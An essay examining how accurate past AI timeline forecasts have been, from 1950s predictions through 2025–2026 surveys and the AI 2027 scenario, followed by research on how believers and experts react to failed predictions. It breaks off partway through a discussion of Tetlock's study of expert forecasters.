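The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, collected 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, reduced each prediction to a single year. Armstrong used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the 50% date when a forecaster gave one. The resulting years often differed by fifty years.

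Two checks found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A later check in AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI, whereas the theory implies that older people should expect AI much sooner. The theory may still hold for predictions about uploading human minds into computers, where it began, because uploading would be a more direct escape from death.

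There was more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. About a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, put AI 16–25 years in the future, and the 15 that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. This habit doesn't explain today's short timelines, since a forecast of AGI in three years is far shorter than that.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace explained that they had misread a column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they had taken it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four other people therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted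 the predictions again:

| Forecaster | AI in 10–25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups look quite different. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the optimism of AGI researchers may partly reflect who chooses the field. The same is probably true of AI safety researchers.

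The paper's explanation for poor forecasts doesn't depend on the error. Experts judge best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on AGI dates. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts and predicting events along the way.

### Which forecasts do better

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of forecasts about many technologies affected their accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods beat qualitative ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether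 something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

Forecasters' dates for new technologies were as likely to be too late as too early. This is some evidence against a general rule that technology forecasters are too optimistic.

Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, although the reason is unclear from the data. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar difference in a 1967 list by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did.

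Short AI timelines have several of these advantages, since they concern computers, look only a few years ahead and often start from a measured trend. But nobody has a measured trend for transformative AI itself. A forecaster can extend the time horizon or a company's revenue with some confidence, but must then decide what level would amount to transformative AI, which relies on the kind of expert judgement that did worse on timing.

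### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, to learn whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions about technology, and had people judge each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky reported the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The hit rates in the fourth column exclude ambiguous cases, and those in the last column count them as wrong.

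| Writer | Correct / incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

A hit rate means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse on difficult predictions, with one correct and 16 incorrect. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be correct.

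Karnofsky thought the overall record was fine and argued that current AI forecasts should do better, because forecasters now spend far more time on them and state their uncertainty. But only 18 of the predictions with a clear verdict were difficult, purely technological and firmly dated, and 11 of those were correct. Eighteen predictions are too few to show much about how well people predict difficult technology decades ahead.

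Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. This made scoring possible, but the scores measure whether something happened more than when. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, had already encountered the problem in a 2012 study for the US defence department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins warned against forecasts without dates, measurable quantities or events that anyone could check.

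Judging vague predictions is also subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model and Arb's human judges agreed on seven of the ten predictions that both had scored. With that much disagreement, the gap between Asimov's 44% and Clarke's 47% is too small to be meaningful, though Heinlein's poor record on difficult predictions probably is meaningful.

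The choice of forecasters matters even more. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of three novelists. According to the EA Forum summary *Dan Luu*, Luu concluded that the futurists' record was quite bad and saw this as a reason to doubt current efforts to predict the distant future. Karnofsky's review of other studies shows that the time span also matters. About half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 were at least weakly true. Among his predictions about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

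Forecasters can reduce these problems by publishing checkable predictions and grading all of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses were events that happened later than predicted. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on products and company behaviour and 38% on geopolitics and investment. Self-grading is a weakness, but the report publishes a reason for every verdict so that readers can dispute it.

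### Yudkowsky's early dates

The AI safety community has its own early misses. Before he turned to safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked towards the creation of smarter-than-human AI, which he called the Singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date of 2010, provided that work started soon. He wrote that he would prefer 2005 and that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it.

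A missed target doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but Yudkowsky soon made forecasts too, and their dates have now passed. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel also quotes an essay, last updated in 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He expected it to destroy humanity unless someone built superintelligence first.

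In a January 2001 email, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for moving his date earlier. He thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and he had cut his estimate of the computing power it would need by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neither reason was based on observed progress in AI. Modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, so he was wrong about how AI would arrive as well as when.

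This case is weak evidence about the accuracy of the community as a whole. Garfinkel admits he picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, and Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the nanotechnology essay. He has since disowned everything he wrote up to 2001. But the case shows that a forecaster can move a date sharply because of an untested theory. Forecasters in 2026 have more evidence, because they can compare last year's predictions with what AI can do now.

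### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Before 2025, AI forecasts had a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and its author's first impression was that they had judged the overall pace about right. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

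At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project of the forecasting organisation Sage, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed all 421 responses. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the survey tests the forecasts of people with fairly short timelines.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
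|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

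The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two tests. The group was therefore fairly accurate about benchmarks and didn't clearly lean towards optimism. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and this helped some of those who answered late.

Revenue was much harder to predict. The revenue figures are annualized from a single period, and the survey's starting figure used an outdated OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given almost $22 billion from that total. The outdated number therefore explains about 40% of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, by 4.8 times in a year.

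The group was less consistent about risk. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk and a 65% chance for the risk of models acting on their own, and both happened. It gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

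Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, and her errors differed from the group's. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also expected revenue of $17 billion, slightly above the median forecast. She pointed out that this pattern is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

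### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored people with more conventional credentials. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. AI exceeded both groups' expectations, and the superforecasters were further off:

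| AI outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are far from independent, because all of them depended on rapid progress in language models. The true shift in the odds towards the experts is therefore much smaller than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the ratios. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

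Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper by 2024 than it was. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Assuming no change works well for questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, but it would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. Superforecasters may have applied to AI some of the caution that serves them well on other questions.

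The institute's standing panel is called LEAP, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its questions are newer, but AI passed many of the forecasts within a year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours joined the panel in August 2025. In his October 2026 review, Todd compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened:

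| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
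| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by mid-2026 its panel of experts and superforecasters had also changed direction, raising their expectations of AI's impact over nine months.

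He traced his errors to two habits. He treated the faster progress that began in 2024 as possibly temporary, and often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. At low scores, progress is closer to multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a model at 10% to gain another two points will therefore forecast far too low a score.

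### Mathematics, 28 years early

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

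Hardly anyone did much better. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The error fits a distinction that Armstrong and Sotala made in 2012. They thought people could predict steady work reasonably well but not insight, and observed that mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve a major problem. A forecaster who accepts this should have a very wide distribution, with a real chance of both early and late dates. In mathematics the surprise came early, although people often cite the unpredictability of insight as a reason to expect long timelines.

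### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

Cotra based her forecast for 2026 mainly on the long-run trend. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 50% success was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up recently, she raised this to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

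Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with ten months of the year left. She now guessed that AI would reach a time horizon of more than 100 hours on similar tasks by December, if it was still possible to measure.

METR was already having difficulty with that measurement. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few long tasks and had only guessed how long people would need for many of them. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On that measure, Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours was only slightly low, and her revision overshot.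 The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect when they admit an error.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The writers of *AI 2027* had made enough numerical predictions to measure how fast the world was moving compared with their story. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025. For each prediction, they estimated:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it really took

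In the scenario, the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI also sped up research less than the forecasters had assumed, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

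OpenAI's revenue, on the other hand, was about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, well above the scenario's figure of $38 billion for the largest AI company.

The overall figure of about 65% depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do.

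The figure rose to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. The choice of average in February changed the figure by about as much as the next six months of progress did, so the rise is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Every version is below 100%, so *AI 2027* was too fast overall, but it was closer to the truth than most of the cautious forecasts.

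The scenario has AI automate coding at the start of 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. At the new figure of 70–90% of that pace, counted from April 2025, automated coding would arrive between March and October 2027, and superintelligence between about April 2028 and March 2029. This assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which is doubtful because the later events depend on AI accelerating its own development, and none of the graded predictions covered that.

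Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the scenario's descriptions accurate too. AI agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to gain wide use as personal assistants, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. But the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real gap was about two months or less. They also admitted that some descriptions were already true when they wrote them. As with the State of AI Report, the forecasters graded their own predictions.

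### What company leaders promised

Todd found that the main group whose forecasts had been too optimistic was the heads of AI companies, who are often suspected of exaggerating to attract investors. They were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take between six and 18 months would have done well. This rule doesn't cover the boldest claims, such as Elon Musk's failed prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

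In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt examined Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true, though the details were complicated. He also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, since Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's code by then, but some employees reported that it sped them up by only 20–40%.

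Anthropic went further than its rivals by adopting an official date. In March 2025 it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks. The company gave no probability, and no test of whether such AI existed. Greenblatt proposed three. The AI would have to be able to:

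- automate AI research almost completely;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI clearly couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Greenblatt also worked out that for powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and replace them almost entirely by December. Evidence on the first step conflicts. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in coding in April 2026, which would put the company ahead of schedule, but Kokotajlo estimated only a twofold speed-up in August, which would put it well behind. METR measured a gain of between 4% and 20%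 in its trial, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Amodei said that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved theorems, and AI can already do this. Greenblatt's argument against the early-2027 date relied on a trend that implied AI would reach a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but AI reached that level in April. These facts don't make the early-2027 date likely, but they show that a sceptic can be right to doubt a bold claim and still underestimate progress.

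Outsiders' guesses can differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about level with top human forecasters, so Cowen's estimate was much closer than Silver's.

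### From test scores to transformative AI

Someone who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 may still be wrong about transformative AI. An outcome is evidence for one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. Two people can expect the same score on FrontierMath and disagree by decades about when AI will automate remote work, because they disagree about how much the score matters. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example.

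In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference in favour of those with longer timelines wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, how accurately people predicted the near future had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

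Benchmarks also leave out much of the work they are meant to represent. The tasks in RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, and an AI mostly does them one at a time. A real research team handles many projects at once in a program with millions of lines of code. An AI could therefore exceed the human reference score, as one did in 2025, long before it could replace the team.

However, this gap can close sooner than forecasters expect. Todd had doubted that AI good at FrontierMath would soon make discoveries, but it did within about a year. Revenue also grew faster than almost everyone predicted, which is hard to explain if models were improving only on tests. Both facts support somewhat shorter timelines, but mathematics has answers that a computer can check, and revenue measures what customers will pay for, not which jobs AI can do without their help.

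The most direct test of the tournament's forecasters comes in 2030, the deadline for a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only about 1.1.

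## What research on failed predictions has found

When a predicted date passes, forecasters don't always revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Some decide that they were nearly right, and others stop mentioning the date. Psychologists and sociologists have studied these reactions since the 1950s, mostly in small religious groups that expected a catastrophe on a particular day. In the best-known study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), three psychologists reported that believers became more committed after the prophecy failed. Archival research has cast serious doubt on that account. Studies of political experts are more relevant to AI forecasters, because these experts also give probabilities and expect to keep forecasting.

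### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

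According to their book, the group had made little effort to recruit before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced early on the 21st that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves and said they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the aliens came then.

Festinger explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which he set out in full a year later. People find it unpleasant to hold beliefs that conflict with each other or with their own behaviour, and they relieve the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. A believer who has lost a job over a prophecy can't undo that, and giving up the belief would make the sacrifice look foolish. Making an excuse for the failed prophecy is less painful, and the excuse becomes more convincing when other people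 accept it, so the believer has a reason to recruit.

Festinger and his co-authors didn't expect this after every failed prophecy. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions they set:

1. People believe the prediction with deep conviction.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to contradict it clearly.
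4. There is undeniable evidence that it was wrong.
5. The believers have support from one another.

### What the archive contained

Thomas Kelly, a political scientist by training, concludes in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) that every major claim in the book is false. He checked the story against the researchers' notes, transcripts and telephone logs in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. He also used UFO magazines from the period, Martin's written messages from the aliens, and books of her later teachings.

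The researchers' own notes contain many examples of recruiting before the flood was due. Martin told an observer that her job until the flood was to gather new followers. Her closest supporters were a doctor, Charles Laughead, and his wife Lillian, who sent out copies of her messages. Festinger and his co-authors wrote that more than fifty people received Laughead's first announcement and that apparently none of them had published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

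The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a visiting salesman of cemetery plots, and they counted this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used that visit to illustrate how hard the group was recruiting.

The burst of publicity after the date was brief. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment. Martin fled the area, the group broke up, and in 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly went through 24 volumes of her teachings and found no defence of the flood prophecy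 or of the message that had explained its failure.

The researchers also helped produce the reaction they were studying. Members of the group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, Brother Henry, and he encouraged them. On the night the prediction failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began writing the message that God had called off the flood.

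Another observer, Liz Williams, made up a dream about a flood and faked messages from aliens. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed her real purpose and told the psychologist to stop investigating. The researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

Part of the original claim may still hold. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs whom The Debrief interviewed, thought Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruitment and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened despite the failed prophecy. He also didn't think the study's flaws did much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly holds that only belief in the specific prophecy counts. Festinger and his co-authors had applied that standard themselves, since they never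 suggested that a failed date for Christ's return should have turned anyone against Christianity.

Even by that standard, Kelly's evidence is less clear-cut than he suggests. Laughead told the same UFO magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which is closer to an excuse than to an admission of error. Legal trouble also helped break up the group. Martin's husband expected the police at the house six days after the failed date, and a court had taken custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. The breakup is therefore weaker evidence of lost faith than if members had left without that pressure. Kelly's evidence that the psychologists misled readers on purpose is strongest for the recruiting before the date, because they recorded it in their notes and then played it down. In any case, a small group with so many undercover researchers, one of them an honoured member,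 can't support a general rule about how believers react.

### Whether groups survive

Scholars of religion had long accepted that groups usually survive a failed prophecy, even if they don't recruit harder. J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups, and Lorne Dawson's 1999 review concluded that many groups survive them.

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes this too. Surviving groups are easier to find than vanished ones, so scholars' case studies will overstate how often groups survive. Scholars have also counted some groups as survivors that did not survive. Kelly reports that two of Melton's five examples broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified. Dawson included a Canadian group that was already defunct according to the source he used. Kelly concludes that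 the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups fare better when they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations.

The Millerites fit that last pattern. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Most drifted away after that date passed. A small minority decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of this group. A historian who started from today's Adventists would see a movement that survived its failed prophecy, even though most Millerites left.

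The Jehovah's Witnesses have also survived several failed predictions. But Joseph Zygmunt, who reviewed their history in 1970, found that these failures reduced their efforts to win converts. Richard Singelenberg found the same among Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy for 1975. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported that an American Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after its predicted date passed.

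*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objects that scholars have reduced Festinger's work to the question of whether believers recruit others after a prediction fails. The objection is fair, because people can keep a belief without trying to spread it, and an organisation can last for a century after its members have stopped believing in the predicted date.

### Twenty dates in fifteen years

The most detailed record of repeated failed predictions concerns a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana. Its leader, Leland Jensen, predicted that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of the world's population within an hour. Members built fallout shelters and distributed thousands of leaflets. The sociologist Robert Balch and two students spent the night of the predicted war in three of the shelters, and his research team kept studying the group until 1996.

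In 1980 the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, and Jensen reacted much as Festinger would have expected. He claimed that a seven-year period of tribulation had begun on schedule and urged his followers to teach as never before. He had brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Recruitment stopped and attendance at meetings fell sharply. Even so, nobody left for six months, and those who then left usually cited doctrinal disputes or personal quarrels.

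Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made twenty dated predictions by 1995. Balch and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven types:

- The prediction had come true spiritually.
- It had come true physically, but in an unexpected way.
- They had miscalculated the date.
- It was only a human prediction and not a prophecy from God.
- They had a duty to warn people even though they were unsure.
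- God had granted a reprieve.
- God was testing the members' faith.

Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York in November 1992. When terrorists set off an ordinary bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he used a biblical reference to "a season" to count the prediction as correct. In 1994, after five more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

Ordinary members changed much more than their leaders. Before the second date, in 1986, they were already suggesting that Jensen might be wrong or that God might be testing them again. They hardly prepared, and went to work as usual the morning after. By the 1990s the predictions had shrunk from global catastrophe to local disasters leading up to it, and members devoted themselves to committees, a choir and a television programme. A former official said they had become "desensitized" and would mostly be shocked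 if a prediction came true. They kept the sect's apocalyptic language and most of them still believed in Jensen's mission, but the dates no longer affected what they did.

Balch and colleagues studied one sect, which had fewer than 100 known members by 1994, and they call their findings more suggestive than conclusive. Still, the findings show that a leader's public confidence is a poor guide to what followers believe.

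### Five dollars now or five hundred later

*The Economics of Faith* (2016), by the economists Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha, Ernesto Dal Bó and Justin Rao, describes an experiment that used money to measure belief in a prophecy, because what people say about a prophecy may differ from what they believe. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, had announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economists offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, payable after it. They made the same offer to a group of Seventh-day Adventists, who didn't accept Camping's prediction.

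Camping's followers were evidently sincere and extremely confident. Nearly all of them chose $5 now even when the alternative was $500 later, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few extra dollars. If we ignore ordinary impatience, the followers' choice makes sense only for someone who sees less than a 1% chance of being able to use the later payment. Many followers had also sold their possessions, according to The Journalist's Resource.

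The economists measured belief before the date, so their experiment can't show how much the followers revised their beliefs afterwards. Camping first claimed that a spiritual judgement had taken place in May and that the world would end on 21 October. That date passed too, and in 2012 he publicly admitted his error and said he would stop looking for dates. Unlike Chase, he recanted after two failures in one year.

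### Dissonance in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in thousands of experiments since 1956, so the theory doesn't depend on Martin's group. In one of the most common designs, participants write an essay against their own opinion. Participants who feel free to refuse can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, so according to the theory they should change their opinion to match it.

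For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after hearing that participation was voluntary, another wrote one on instruction, and a third freely wrote about something neutral. Writing against their own opinion changed people's attitudes compared with writing the neutral essay, but emphasising their freedom made no significant difference. The 1983 experiment they based the test on had only 30 participants, and its reported effect was more than five times as large as is typical in social psychology.

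In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column on QOSHE, defenders of the theory objected that participants who were told to write the essay had still felt fairly free. They pointed to two later analyses of the same data, in which participants who felt freer changed their attitudes more. This is only a correlation, and participants who were already coming to agree with the essay may have felt freer as a result.

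The column also cites a 1975 experiment that is closer to a failed prophecy. C. Daniel Batson gave Christians an article that appeared to show that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine then expressed stronger belief in Jesus's divinity. People can therefore respond to contrary evidence by believing more strongly, as Festinger thought, but the field studies give little reason to expect that they usually do so when a predicted date passes.

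### Tetlock's experts

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts. In earlier work, he asked questions such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would still hold power in 1993 and whether Canada would break up. Experts who were at least 80% confident in their answers were right only 45% of the time.

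To find out how they reacted to being wrong, Tetlock collected three numbers from each expert in advance:

- how confident they were in their own view of the situation;
- how likely the event was if that view was correct;
- how likely it was if the main rival view was correct.

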